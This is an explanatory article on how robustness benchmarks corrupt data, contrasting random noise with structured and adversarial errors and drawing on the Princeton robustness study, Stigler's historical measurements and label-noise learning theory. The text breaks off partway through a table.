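# How realistic are the corruptions in robustness benchmarks? Random noise and structured errors in learning from data

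## What a corruption model assumes, and why the pattern of errors matters

A robustness benchmark tests how well a statistical estimator or machine-learning method performs on flawed data. Usually, the designer takes a dataset that researchers accept as correct, damages part of it by a fixed rule, runs the competing methods on the damaged version, and scores the results against the original. The rule, called the corruption model, determines which data are changed and how. Many benchmarks use a very simple rule, such as flipping 20% of the labels at random or adding independent noise to 30% of the records.

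Unlike random noise, errors in working databases often cluster in one clinic or one batch of samples, recur with the same annotator, and occur more often in items that are harder to measure. A method that performs best under random noise may therefore not perform best under these errors. This is a problem of external validity, which is whether a conclusion reached on a benchmark holds for the real condition that the benchmark represents.

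### Why benchmarks inject errors

Designers add errors on purpose because real ones are hard to study. *Noise Models in Classification* (Sáez, 2022) reviews 72 rules for damaging data and explains that researchers use them because they normally cannot quantify the noise in real data and do not know its characteristics. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (2014), Frénay and Kabán could point to only a few real datasets whose mislabelled items had been identified. When designers add the errors themselves, they know the clean answer for every item and can vary the corruption rate (the fraction of samples that are damaged) separately from the severity (how large the damage to an affected sample is).

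*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) uses a typical protocol. It starts with clean versions of ten well-known tables and adds keyboard typos, two kinds of missing value, swapped cells and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells. The resulting 30 tables are used to compare tools for finding errors. The design controls how many cells are damaged, but has no similar control over which ones.

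This kind of control makes the errors less realistic. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, concluded that the available noise patterns for image labels were either far from reality or uncontrollable. They pointed out that even when the injected error depends on the image, it tends to resemble a neural network's mistakes rather than a person's. The errors people make when labelling images whose true labels are already known are more realistic, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

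### The choices inside a corruption model

*CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool for adding errors to tables and repairing them, with separate settings for the error rate, type and mechanism. The type is what happens to an affected cell, and the mechanism is the rule that determines which cells are affected. Separating them is useful because a benchmark can be realistic in one of these and badly unrealistic in another.

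The meaning of a corruption rate depends on the unit being corrupted. A designer can damage labels, cells, pixels or, in offline reinforcement learning (learning how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience), whole recorded trajectories. If a table has ten columns and the designer damages 10% of its cells at random, about 65% of its rows end up with at least one bad cell, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. If the designer damages 10% of the rows instead, 90% of them stay clean.

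An error can also replace the true value in many ways. Using the wrong unit can multiply a number by ten, and a typist can hit "j" instead of "h". *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35 types of errors and error indicators for tables, grouped into missing, incorrect and redundant data.

Then there is the choice of which samples to damage. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, set out a range of rules for tables with a yes-or-no label. Under the plainest, every label flips with the same probability p, as when a clerk misclicks. Other rules flip labels only where a feature takes a certain value, for instance in records of people in poverty, whose limited access to health care makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. The probability can also depend on the true class, or on a combination of features. It can drift with time, so that a loan record from ten years ago is less reliable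 than last month's:

p(t) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) · |t − t_ref| / (t_max − t_min),

where t_ref is a reference date such as that of the newest record.

Given the features, class and date, these rules all still flip each label independently. Real errors can also depend on each other. A miscalibrated sensor can corrupt a whole afternoon of readings, and an annotator's misreading of an instruction can affect every label they assign. Structured contamination covers errors that depend on a sample's content, group, time or source, or on other errors, while independent noise covers errors that depend on none of these.

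### Huber's contamination and the adversary

Robust statistics, the study of estimators that tolerate bad data, has a classic corruption model of its own. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964. The data come from a mixture,

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where P₀ is the distribution of interest, Q is some other distribution and ε is the corruption rate. One can picture a biased coin for each sample: with probability 1 − ε the sample comes from P₀, and with probability ε it comes from Q. In Huber's original paper P₀ was a normal distribution, ε was a known constant and Q was unknown, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024).

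Errors in this model can be of any severity, since Q can put its values anywhere, but their pattern is much more restricted. The coin flip doesn't depend on the sample's value, so the good samples that remain are still a fair draw from P₀, and the bad ones are independent of each other, a restriction that *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) makes explicit. A theorem about Huber's model has to hold for every Q, but a simulation has to use a particular one, and the choice matters a great deal. If ε is 10% and Q is a wide bell curve centred on the true mean, the bad values pull in both directions and the average stays roughly where it was. If Q instead puts every bad value five standard deviations above the mean, the average moves up by half a standard deviation, however much data there is.

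In adversarial corruption, the errors are those that do the most harm to the learner, and chance does not decide which samples are corrupted. In the strong version, defined by Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, an adversary inspects n samples drawn from the distribution of interest, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that this adversary, unlike the one in Huber's model, sees the actual samples first and can remove good points as well as add bad ones. If it deletes the largest values, for example, the remaining samples are no longer a fair draw from the distribution. A weaker, "oblivious" adversary must choose which samples to replace, and with what values, before seeing the data.

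The adversary is a device for reasoning about the worst case. Few people think real errors are chosen to defeat an estimator, but a guarantee that holds against the adversary also covers every clustered or repeated pattern that affects at most εn samples. The ordinary average has no such guarantee, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance. The median has one, and for normally distributed data in one dimension, Kamath bounds its error at order 1/√n + ε. More data shrink the first term but not the second. No estimator can remove the second term, even in Huber's milder model, because Diakonikolas and Kane show that two normal distributions with means about ε apart can produce exactly the same contaminated distribution when each is mixed with a suitable Q.

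### Label noise as a table of probabilities

In classification the damaged value is usually a label, one of K classes, and researchers describe the damage with transition probabilities. In the notation of Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, the entry

T_ij(x) = P(noisy label = j | true label = i, features = x)

is the chance that an item of class i with features x ends up with label j. The common noise models differ in what they let T depend on.

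Symmetric label noise is the simplest model. Each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other K − 1 classes with probability ε/(K − 1). Class-dependent label noise allows a different probability for each pair of classes, so a truck can be mislabelled as an automobile more often than as a frog, but every truck has the same error probabilities because T does not depend on x. Instance-dependent label noise lets T vary with x. Researchers have generated it by making mislabelling more likely near the boundary between two classes, by making it depend on particular parts of an image, and by giving subgroups different error rates.

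Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Sáez found that authors call the first model "symmetric", "uniform" or "random", and that some use the same words for a variant in which the replacement label can be the true one. With ten classes and a nominal rate of 20%, that variant makes only 18% of the labels wrong. Two papers can therefore both report results for "20% symmetric noise" even though the share of wrong labels differs between them.

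A parallel scheme comes from the statistics of missing data. In 1976, Donald Rubin set out when an analyst can safely ignore the reason values are missing. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates his three mechanisms with a small table of heroes and the number of quests each has completed. If the gaps in the quest column have nothing to do with the data, the values are missing completely at random. If the quest count is missing whenever the hero's name begins with P, it is missing at random, because another column explains the gap. If it is missing whenever it exceeds 5, it is missing not at random, because the lost value itself is the cause.

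Later authors carried the three names over to wrong labels and to errors in tables generally, and on the way the meanings crossed. Frénay and Kabán use "at random" for label errors that depend only on the true class and "not at random" for those that also depend on the features. Chandler and colleagues keep closer to Rubin, with "at random" for errors that depend on another column and "not at random" for errors that depend on the same column. Applied to a column of labels, the two schemes give opposite names to the same error:

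| What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Frénay and Kabán | Chandler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the data | completely at random | completely at random |
| The true label only | at random | not at random |
| A feature in another column | not at random | at random |

It is safer to state the dependence than to rely on the name.

Most users of data don't have enough information to find out which mechanism is at work. The method of Jung and colleagues trains a classifier to predict where the errors in a column are. If it does better than a classifier trained on shuffled error positions, the errors depend on the data. If it does worse when the column itself is withheld, they depend on that column. On 101 tables with values deleted by a known mechanism, the method identified the mechanism correctly about 89% of the time. But it requires the positions of the errors, and in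 that experiment it was also given the clean values. Someone with an ordinary dirty table usually has neither, though a benchmark's designer has both.

### One hundred wrong labels among 1,000 records

A small calculation shows how the placement of errors alone can affect a learner. In a set of 1,000 records with yes-or-no labels, 100 labels are wrong. The learner predicts each record's label by a majority vote among the records most similar to it, and this vote would always be right if every label were correct.

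If the errors are spread evenly, every neighbourhood has about nine right labels for each wrong one, so the vote is right for all 1,000 records. If they are placed at random, the share of wrong labels varies slightly between neighbourhoods, but the vote is still almost always right. With 11 neighbours voting, the chance that six or more have a wrong label is about 0.03%, or less than one record on average in the whole dataset.

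If the same 100 errors all fall in a subgroup of 150 similar records, two thirds of the subgroup's labels are wrong. A learner flexible enough to treat the subgroup separately will then err on all 150 records, including the 50 with correct labels. (If the errors fall at random within the subgroup, a majority vote of 11 neighbours is wrong for about 88% of its records, and a vote of 51 for about 99%.) The corruption rate is still 10%, but the learner's error has risen from zero to 15%. An adversary could do more damage by choosing a subgroup of 199, where the 100 wrong labels just outnumber the 99 right ones.

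If the two classes contribute errors in the same proportions in both cases, the average table of transition probabilities is also identical. A benchmark that copies the rates of confusion between classes from real data, but scatters the errors at random within each class, can therefore match that table exactly without reproducing the damage that the real errors cause.

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, ran this comparison on neural networks with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they changed 20% of the training labels at random, the network still reached close to 100% accuracy on clean test images. When they changed 20% in concentrated groups, accuracy fell to about 80%. To make the groups, they used the features of a network trained on clean data to sort the images of each digit into clusters of similar ones, then gave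 one whole cluster the same wrong label. They explain that a network's prediction tends to follow the most common label among the training images near the test image, so noise does harm only where wrong labels outnumber the correct ones nearby.

The same reasoning explains why some methods still work at very high rates of symmetric noise. With ten classes, the true label remains the most common as long as 1 − ε exceeds ε/9, which holds for noise rates below 90%. If all the wrong labels for a class come from a single other class, the limit is 50%. Drory and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply at roughly these rates.

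The researchers' concentrated noise is a harsh version of structured error, because they mislabeled every example in each affected cluster and drew the clusters in the kind of feature space that a network itself uses. Real mistakes need not follow such clusters so closely, but some do. The researchers give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat.

### One hundred readings from one instrument

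The effect takes a different form in measurements, where every value can be slightly wrong without any of them looking odd. Suppose someone averages n readings of a quantity, each with an error of variance σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/n, so 100 readings give a standard error of 0.10σ.

Let any two errors instead have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because the readings share an instrument or an operator. The variance of the sum then contains n terms of σ² and another n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of readings. Dividing by n² gives

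Var(mean) = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the bracket equals 5.95, so the standard error is about 0.24σ, compared with 0.10σ under the independent formula. The hundred readings estimate the mean about as precisely as 17 independent ones would. Taking more readings hardly helps, because the standard error can never fall below √ρ·σ, which is about 0.22σ here.

Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* describes it as the factor by which a trial must enlarge its sample when it assigns treatments to whole clusters of people. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a practice are identical and measuring more than one of them adds no information.

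A correlation of 0.05 is easy to overlook and hard to detect from the readings themselves. Their scatter around their own average is, if anything, slightly smaller than it would be with independent errors, so the usual calculation gives a standard error just under 0.10σ. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval based on that standard error would contain the true value about 57% of the time.

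Such a correlation can arise from an offset that all the readings share. If an instrument reads half a unit too high, the average of a million readings is also half a unit too high. This is systematic error in the strict sense of NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), the US standards institute's guide to measurement uncertainty, which defines it as the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements minus the value of the quantity. Robust estimators do not help here either. The median resists a minority of wild values, but a shared offset shifts every reading, and therefore the median, by the same amount. In a corruption model, this offset would have a rate of 100% and a low severity, nearly the reverse of the few gross outliers that Huber's model is meant for.

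### Difficulty and ranking

When researchers replace random errors with structured ones, they can ask whether methods do better or worse overall and whether the ranking of methods changes. A ranking reversal occurs when method A beats method B under one corruption model and loses to it under another.

The 1,000 records can illustrate both outcomes. The flexible learner errs on none of them when the wrong labels are spread out and on 150 when they are packed together. Suppose a cruder learner, too simple to treat the subgroup separately, errs on the same 200 records either way. The flexible learner is more accurate in both cases, but its lead shrinks from 200 records to 50. If the real errors are packed together, a benchmark with random flips would then identify the better method but overstate how well it works, which matters to anyone deciding whether the method is good enough to use at all.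 If the cruder learner errs on just 50 records, it is less accurate than the flexible learner under spread errors but more accurate under packed ones, so the same benchmark would favor the wrong method.

Chandler and colleagues applied one automatic cleaning method to tables damaged under each of their three mechanisms. The method found about 65% of the errors each time, but how much cleaning helped depended on the mechanism. The median improvement in a prediction model trained afterwards was 0.7% for errors placed completely at random, 3.5% for errors that depended on another column and 2.9% for errors that depended on the same column. Because the test included only one cleaning method, it can show differences in difficulty but not whether the mechanism changes how methods rank.

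Either comparison isolates the pattern of errors only if the rate and severity stay fixed. Comparing a dataset with 20% of its labels randomly flipped with a real dataset that has 8% wrong labels changes both the rate and the pattern, so a method may do better on the real data only because that data has fewer errors.

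## Robust averages tested on simulated data and on historical measurements

Statisticians faced this problem well before machine-learning researchers did. From 1960 onwards, they compared ways of averaging flawed readings on simulated data, and the ordinary average did badly. In 1977 Stephen Stigler tested eleven estimators on real measurements made between 1761 and the early 1880s of quantities that physicists now know far more precisely. The ordinary average did about as well on these measurements as many of its proposed replacements.

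### Two bad readings in a thousand

*Is statistics too difficult?* (Hampel, 1997) describes a disagreement about how to measure the spread of a set of readings. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, while the mean deviation is the average distance. The astronomer Arthur Eddington reported in 1914 that the mean deviation worked better on his observations. In 1920 the statistician R. A. Fisher proved that the standard deviation is the better measure when the data are exactly normal. On such data the mean deviation has an efficiency of 88%, meaning that it needs 100 readings to match the precision the standard deviation reaches with 88. Statisticians followed Fisher's result and almost entirely stopped using the mean deviation.

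John Tukey reopened the question in 1960. He took a normal population and mixed in a small share ε of readings from a second one, with the same mean but three times the standard deviation:

(1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εN(0, 9).

This is Huber's contamination model with a particular Q. Tukey asked his readers whether the 88% would rise, fall or stay the same as ε grew from zero. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) reprints the puzzle.

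The answer follows from three averages. For the mixture, the variance is 1 + 8ε, the mean fourth power of a reading's distance from the centre is 3(1 + 80ε), and the mean distance is √(2/π)·(1 + 2ε). The two measures of spread have different scales, so the fair comparison divides each one's variance by the square of its own typical value. In large samples, the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is then

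E(ε) = ¼[3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1].

| Share of wide readings (ε) | Efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 102% |
| 1% | 144% |
| 5% | 203% |
| 10% | 190% |

The ranking reverses at about ε = 0.0018, or two wide readings in 1,000. Tukey printed 0.018, which Huber later corrected. According to *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014), the result surprised most statisticians of the time. The precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth powers of the readings' deviations from the mean, and a wide reading contributes on average 81 times as much to these as an ordinary one. At ε = 0.002, the one reading in 500 that is wide therefore supplies about 14% of their sum.

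Nobody looking at such data would notice anything wrong, because even a reading from the wide population falls within three ordinary standard deviations of the centre 68% of the time. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers it Tukey's decisive insight that barely detectable departures from normality are the ones to worry about, because people notice the gross ones.

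### Estimating the centre

The same mixture also makes the mean a worse estimate of the centre, though the damage is less severe. With n readings, the mean's variance is (1 + 8ε)/n. The median, the middle reading in order of size, has a variance of about 1.57/n for clean normal data, well above the mean's 1/n. When ε reaches 10%, both variances are 1.80/n.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the readings at each end and averages the rest. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% efficiency for every contamination fraction ε up to 10%, while the plain mean drops to about 70%.

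M-estimators reduce the influence of distant readings without fixing in advance how many to discard. The mean is the value T at which the differences xᵢ − T add up to zero. An M-estimator first passes each difference through a function ψ and solves

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0.

In Huber's version, ψ leaves differences up to a limit k unchanged and counts anything larger as k, so a reading beyond the limit has no more influence than one at the limit. Hampel proposed "redescending" versions, in which a reading's influence eventually declines as its distance from the centre increases. In one of them, the influence grows until the reading is 2.5 times the median distance from the centre, stays constant until 4.5 times, and then falls to zero at 9.5 times.

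### The Princeton study

By 1970 there were dozens of such proposals and no agreed way to choose among them. Tukey, Huber, Hampel, David Andrews, Peter Bickel and W. H. Rogers spent the 1970–71 academic year at Princeton comparing them by simulation, and published the results in 1972 as *Robust Estimates of Location*. Kafadar counts 64 estimators in the study, while Huber recalls about 68, tested under about 40 combinations of sample size and error distribution.

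The researchers generated most of the simulated errors by dividing a normal variable by an independent positive one. Dividing by a constant gives normal errors, and other divisors give Tukey's mixtures, Student's t-distributions and the "slash", whose divisor is uniform between 0 and 1. That divisor is often close to zero, which produces enormous errors. The researchers also used a "one-wild" sample, in which exactly one reading comes from a population with ten times the standard deviation of the rest. Kafadar calls three of these cases the corners of the study, describing the normal as extremely optimistic, the slash as extremely unrealistic, and the one-wild sample as the case of a single outlier.

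The division also made it easier to compare good estimators, whose differences were smaller than the random variation of an ordinary simulation. Whoever runs the simulation knows the divisors, and so knows how noisy each reading is, but the estimators don't use this information. Tukey used it to calculate part of each estimator's variance exactly instead of simulating it, a trick he called a Monte Carlo swindle. The errors in the study were chosen partly because they made this calculation possible.

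Tukey mainly wanted to find compromise estimators that work well for errors ranging from normal to very heavy-tailed. The plain mean did so badly by this standard that Hampel said it served in the book as a reference point, to show how bad it is. The redescending M-estimators that Hampel designed during the study did much better, and Huber still ranked them slightly above Tukey's later and more popular "biweight".

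The choice of how heavy to make the tails was largely a matter of opinion. Tukey thought the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom was too close to normal to be worth including, until Huber persuaded him. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too heavy-tailed to be of practical interest.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had analysed nine long series of careful observations and found that t-distributions with about five to nine degrees of freedom described the errors well. These distributions have lighter tails than the slash. Hampel calculated that the mean is 80% to 93% efficient for such errors, so it loses some efficiency, but far less than under the slash. Errors are worse in routine data. Hampel collected reports of gross errors in 8–12% of the medical values checked at one clinic and in 5–7% of a set of seismogram readings. Hampel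 therefore thought that Tukey's mixture had realistic error rates but that its errors, with three times the normal spread, were too mild.

The first round of the study also left out a method that many working scientists used: rejecting outliers and averaging the rest. Bickel, Hampel and Huber added it in a later round in 1972. Hampel concluded that any halfway reasonable rejection rule at least prevents the worst errors, so the plain mean in the simulations was a weaker baseline than the mean that careful people computed after rejecting outliers.

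### Stigler's test on real measurements

All of this evidence came from simulated errors. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, instead used old measurements of constants that are now known almost exactly. His twenty data sets came from the 1761 observations of the sun's parallax, the 1798 measurements of the Earth's mean density, and measurements of the speed of light from around 1880. The parallax is half the apparent width of the Earth seen from the sun. Its modern value is 8.798 seconds of arc, but the 53 values by James Short that Random Services reprints from Stigler include 7.33 and 10.34.

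Stigler applied eleven estimators to the data sets and judged each by how close its result came to the modern value of the constant. Light trimming improved somewhat on the plain mean, but the plain mean compared favourably with many of the recently proposed estimators. This finding contradicts the impression left by the Princeton study but not its mathematics, since lightly trimmed means had also done well on Tukey's mixture.

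Henry Cavendish's measurements of the Earth's density show how trimming can help. Most of the 29 readings that Guilford Press reproduces from Stigler's paper lie between 5.2 and 5.9 times the density of water, but two are unusually low, at 4.88 and 4.07. The plain mean is 5.42. Dropping the three highest and three lowest readings raises it to 5.46, which is also the median and the value that Huber's M-estimator gives with a typical setting. These robust estimates are closer than the plain mean to the modern figure of about 5.51.

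The robust averages' advantage depends on chance, however. They would have lost it if Cavendish's apparatus had read 0.10 higher throughout, with the same scatter and the same two stray readings.

| Estimator | Actual readings | Distance from 5.51 | Every reading 0.10 higher | Distance from 5.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.42 | 0.09 | 5.52 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean (three dropped at each end) | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.56 | 0.05 |
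| Median | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.56 | 0.05 |

With the offset, the mean has by far the smallest error, because the stray readings now pull it towards the true value. A bias shared by the whole data set can therefore reverse the ranking in a test scored against the true value, even though the estimators handle outliers as before.

### How much of the score was bias

For the speed of light, the bias was large. Albert Michelson made 100 determinations in 1879, and Stigler divided them into five sets of 20. The web chapter *5.1 Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* converts the modern speed to a speed in air by reversing Michelson's correction, and gets a value close to 299,700 km/s. All but two of the 100 readings are higher. Trimming at least two readings from each end of any set therefore leaves only readings that are too high, so their average is also too high.

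The readings average about 299,852 km/s, some 150 km/s too high, with a standard deviation of 79 km/s. If the errors within a set of 20 were independent apart from this shared bias, the mean's standard error would be about 18 km/s. An estimator with a variance 20% lower would be clearly better by the standards of the Princeton study, but here its typical distance from the true value would shrink only from 153.0 to 152.8 km/s, because the bias makes up nearly all of it. The estimator that comes closest in such a set is therefore the one that happens to give the lowest value.

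The same problem affects any overall score. The constants have different units, so their errors need a common scale before they can be combined. One natural method is to divide each estimator's error by the average error of all the estimators on that data set. Where bias dominates, every estimator then scores close to 1, and averaging over many such sets makes the estimators look alike even if they differ in precision. The twenty sets were also not independent, because five of them came from one experimenter's apparatus in a single summer and shared most of its bias.

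Critics raised the issue in the discussion printed with the paper. Hampel, who had a stake as one of the Princeton authors, later called it a basic conceptual flaw that Stigler had ignored systematic errors and their consequences, and added that Stigler's closing reply contained a mathematical error. "Ignored" is too strong, since Stigler's abstract lists the bias of the data sets among the paper's subjects, but the objection does limit what the comparison can show. Stigler was right that, for a physicist measuring the speed of light in 1879, the choice of average hardly mattered and effort was better spent on the apparatus. But the Michelson sets contain almost no information for a statistician who wants to know which average copes best with scatter and stray values.

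### What the original reports show

Later readers of the experimenters' own accounts found structure that a list of the numbers doesn't show. Michelson took the readings on 18 days between 5 June and 2 July, as many as ten on some days and none on others. Stigler grouped them into five batches of 20 for convenience, and several researchers assumed that Michelson had worked in those batches. The temperature ranged from just under 60°F to 90°F, although the readings show little sign of an effect from it. According to DASL's *Michelson*, a page in an online library of teaching data, each of the 100 values summarises a set of observations, and these sets differ widely in size. The values are therefore unlikely to be equally precise, whereas a simulation with a single error distribution would make them so.

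Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the speed of light are a better test of what counts as an outlier. Newcomb timed light 66 times over a path of about 7.4 kilometres. Two of the resulting speeds stand out, one above 300,600 km/s and the other above 300,100 km/s. Newcomb excluded the first and kept the second. On a histogram or a boxplot, both look like the kind of isolated accident that Tukey's wide population represents.

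*5.2 Newcomb, self-educated polymath, and his data*, from the same web book, plots the readings by date and observer, which makes the second outlier look less strange. It is one of four readings that a naval ensign named Holcombe took on 31 July. The lowest speed in the series is also among those four, so the whole day was erratic. Newcomb graded each observation for quality and gave the top grade only to Holcombe's last reading that day. A trimmed mean would discard the day's extreme values as if they were unrelated, but an analyst with the logbook could investigate what went wrong that day.

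### Semisystematic errors

In 1895 Newcomb used the term "semisystematic" for errors that are partly shared between readings. They arise from background conditions that change slowly, so neighbouring readings share more of their error than distant ones do. In 1886, long before Tukey, Newcomb had also proposed modelling measurement errors as mixtures of normal distributions. Tukey and the Princeton group simulated such mixtures but left out the dependence between errors.

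Hampel argues that the dependence is nearly universal, even in the best physical data. He and his colleagues found it in about 3,000 measurements of the speed of light published in 1935, and in hundreds of careful weighings of a one-kilogram standard by the US National Bureau of Standards. Stretches of data that looked stable by the usual quality-control criteria were correlated too. In a series of 135 chemical measurements that William Gosset ("Student") published in 1927, the true variance of the mean was about 20 times what the formula for independent data gives. The real standard error was therefore some 4.5 times the calculated one, and the mean of the 135 readings was only about as precise as the mean of seven independent ones.

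If every pair of readings is equally correlated, the standard error eventually stops falling as more readings are taken. In Hampel's model, the correlation fades with the distance between readings, but so slowly that the variance of the mean of n readings shrinks like n^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1, instead of like 1/n. If α is 0.5, taking 100 times as many readings reduces the standard error by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 if the errors were independent.

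Dependence of this kind can shrink the gap between estimators without changing their ranking. Suppose an observer takes ten readings on each of ten days. The individual errors have standard deviation σ, and each day's readings share an offset with standard deviation σ/2. The daily offsets contribute 0.025σ² to the variance of the overall mean, and the individual errors contribute 0.010σ². An estimator that cuts the contribution from individual errors by 30%, but leaves the contribution from the offsets unchanged, lowers the total variance from 0.035σ² to 0.032σ², or by about 9%. In a simulation with independent errors, the same estimator would lower the variance by 30%.

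Checking the shape of the error distribution does little to reveal correlations between errors. Jeffreys found that the series whose errors looked closest to normal tended to have the strongest correlations. Someone who tests a data set only for heavy tails, which the Princeton simulations varied, may therefore be most reassured by the data with the most strongly correlated errors.

Hampel adds that the damage is greatest when the aim is to measure an absolute constant. If an experimenter instead compares two treatments by alternating them within short blocks of time, both are exposed to nearly the same background error, and most of it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The gains the Princeton group measured could largely remain in such an experiment. Stigler's data cannot test this, because all twenty sets are measurements of absolute constants.

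## What can be proved about learning under random, bounded and adversarial label errors

Tests on simulated or historical data can only compare existing methods, but a theorem can cover every possible method. For one of the simplest problems in machine learning, theorists have worked out what efficient methods can achieve under three assumptions about wrong labels. The results range from nearly perfect learning to no better than guessing, depending on the assumption.

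The problem is to separate two classes with a plane. Each item is a list of d numbers, x, and its true label is + or − depending on its side of a hidden plane:

f(x) = sign(w·x − θ).

A learner receives labelled examples and produces a rule for predicting the labels of new items. A halfspace is a rule that labels each item by which side of a plane it falls on. If the labels are correct, linear programming finds a separating plane efficiently, meaning in time that grows only as a power of d, the number of features, and of 1/ε, where ε is the error the user will tolerate. Most of the theorems make no assumption about how the items are distributed, so they must hold for even the hardest distribution.

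### When every label flips with the same probability

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the mildest assumption, random classification noise. This is symmetric label noise with two classes and a flip rate η below one half. A rule that is wrong on a fraction q of the items disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = η + q(1 − 2η).

The true rule makes no errors (q = 0), so it disagrees with the fewest labels on average. If η is 20%, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule that is wrong on 10% of the items disagrees with 26%, so a learner can tell them apart with a large enough sample. But Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general.

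Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, found a way around the search. Most learning algorithms can work with averages over many examples and never need to look at individual ones. Kearns called a request for such an average a statistical query. One query might ask what share of people both smoke and are ill. Suppose 30% of people smoke, 20% smoke and are ill, and a fifth of the health labels are flipped. The noisy data then show 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. For a query of this kind, the correction is

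P = (P_noisy − ηp)/(1 − 2η),

where p is the share of items for which the label affects the answer, here the 30% who smoke. This gives (0.18 − 0.06)/0.6 = 0.20, the true share. If the flip rate is unknown, the learner can try a series of guesses for η and keep the rule that best fits the noisy labels. Noise does increase the amount of data needed. The main term in Kearns's bound grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 3 times the noise-free amount at a flip rate of 20% and 100 times at 45%.

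The correction makes any efficient statistical-query algorithm tolerant of random flips, and in 1996 Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala used this connection to learn halfspaces efficiently. The best-known exception is parity, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of yes-or-no features contains an odd number of yeses. With clean labels, a learner can find the subset by solving a system of linear equations, but it can't find it from a feasible number of averages. Whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn parities from randomly flipped labels was still open in September 2026, according to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026).

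Kearns also considered errors that come in bursts, as when a machine malfunctions and mislabels everything for an hour. If the bursts are unrelated to which items arrive, and the average error rate stays below a known limit under one half, learning is essentially no harder than with independent flips, because the learner can shuffle the examples. Clustering in time does more harm when physical measurements are averaged. Learning is harder when the errors depend on the item.

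All of this applies to two classes. With three or more, even errors that depend only on the true class can be hard to handle, as Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*. For some tables of flip rates, no efficient statistical-query algorithm reaches the best possible error, even if it is given the table. The trouble arises when the labels of one class look like a mixture of the others:

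| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The correct label is the most common one in every row, but an equal mixture of A and B items produces labels in the same proportions as C items. Symmetric noise at moderate rates doesn't create this ambiguity, and existing methods can handle it efficiently by inverting the table. A multiclass benchmark with symmetric flips may therefore test an easier case than one with class-dependent flips.

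### When the flip rate has a ceiling

Massart noise is instance-dependent label noise in which the flip probability η(x) is unknown to the learner but never exceeds a bound η below one half. Equivalently, an adversary gains control of each label independently with probability η and may flip it or leave it alone. The bound rules out an annotator who labels every poodle a cat, because the flip rate for poodles would be 100%.

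Sloan asked in 1988 whether efficient learning was possible under an equivalent assumption. For three decades, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when each label had at most a 1% chance of being flipped. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for halfspaces, with an error of at most η + ε, where η is the maximum chance of a flip and ε can be made arbitrarily small.

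Their algorithm looks for a plane with a low average loss. If the plane passes through the origin and w has length 1, an item's expected loss is roughly

(err(x) − η)·|w·x|,

where err(x) is the probability that the plane's prediction disagrees with the item's noisy label, and |w·x| is the item's distance from the plane. The plane with the lowest loss may do badly overall, but its predictions for items beyond some distance have an error of at most about η. The algorithm keeps those predictions, removes those items, and repeats the process on the rest. Its final rule is therefore a list of planes.

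### Why fewer flips can be harder

This repetition is unnecessary if every label flips at rate η and the data have a clear gap around the true plane. An item on the correct side of a plane has err(x) = η and adds nothing to the loss, while an item on the wrong side adds (1 − 2η)|w·x|. The true plane therefore has a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

Removing some of the flips can spoil this. Suppose all items are truly positive, with 80% at (1, 0) and 20% at (−0.1, 0.1), and η is 20%.

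| Direction w | Items misclassified | Loss if all labels flip at 20% | Loss if the larger group has clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | None | 0 | −0.096 |
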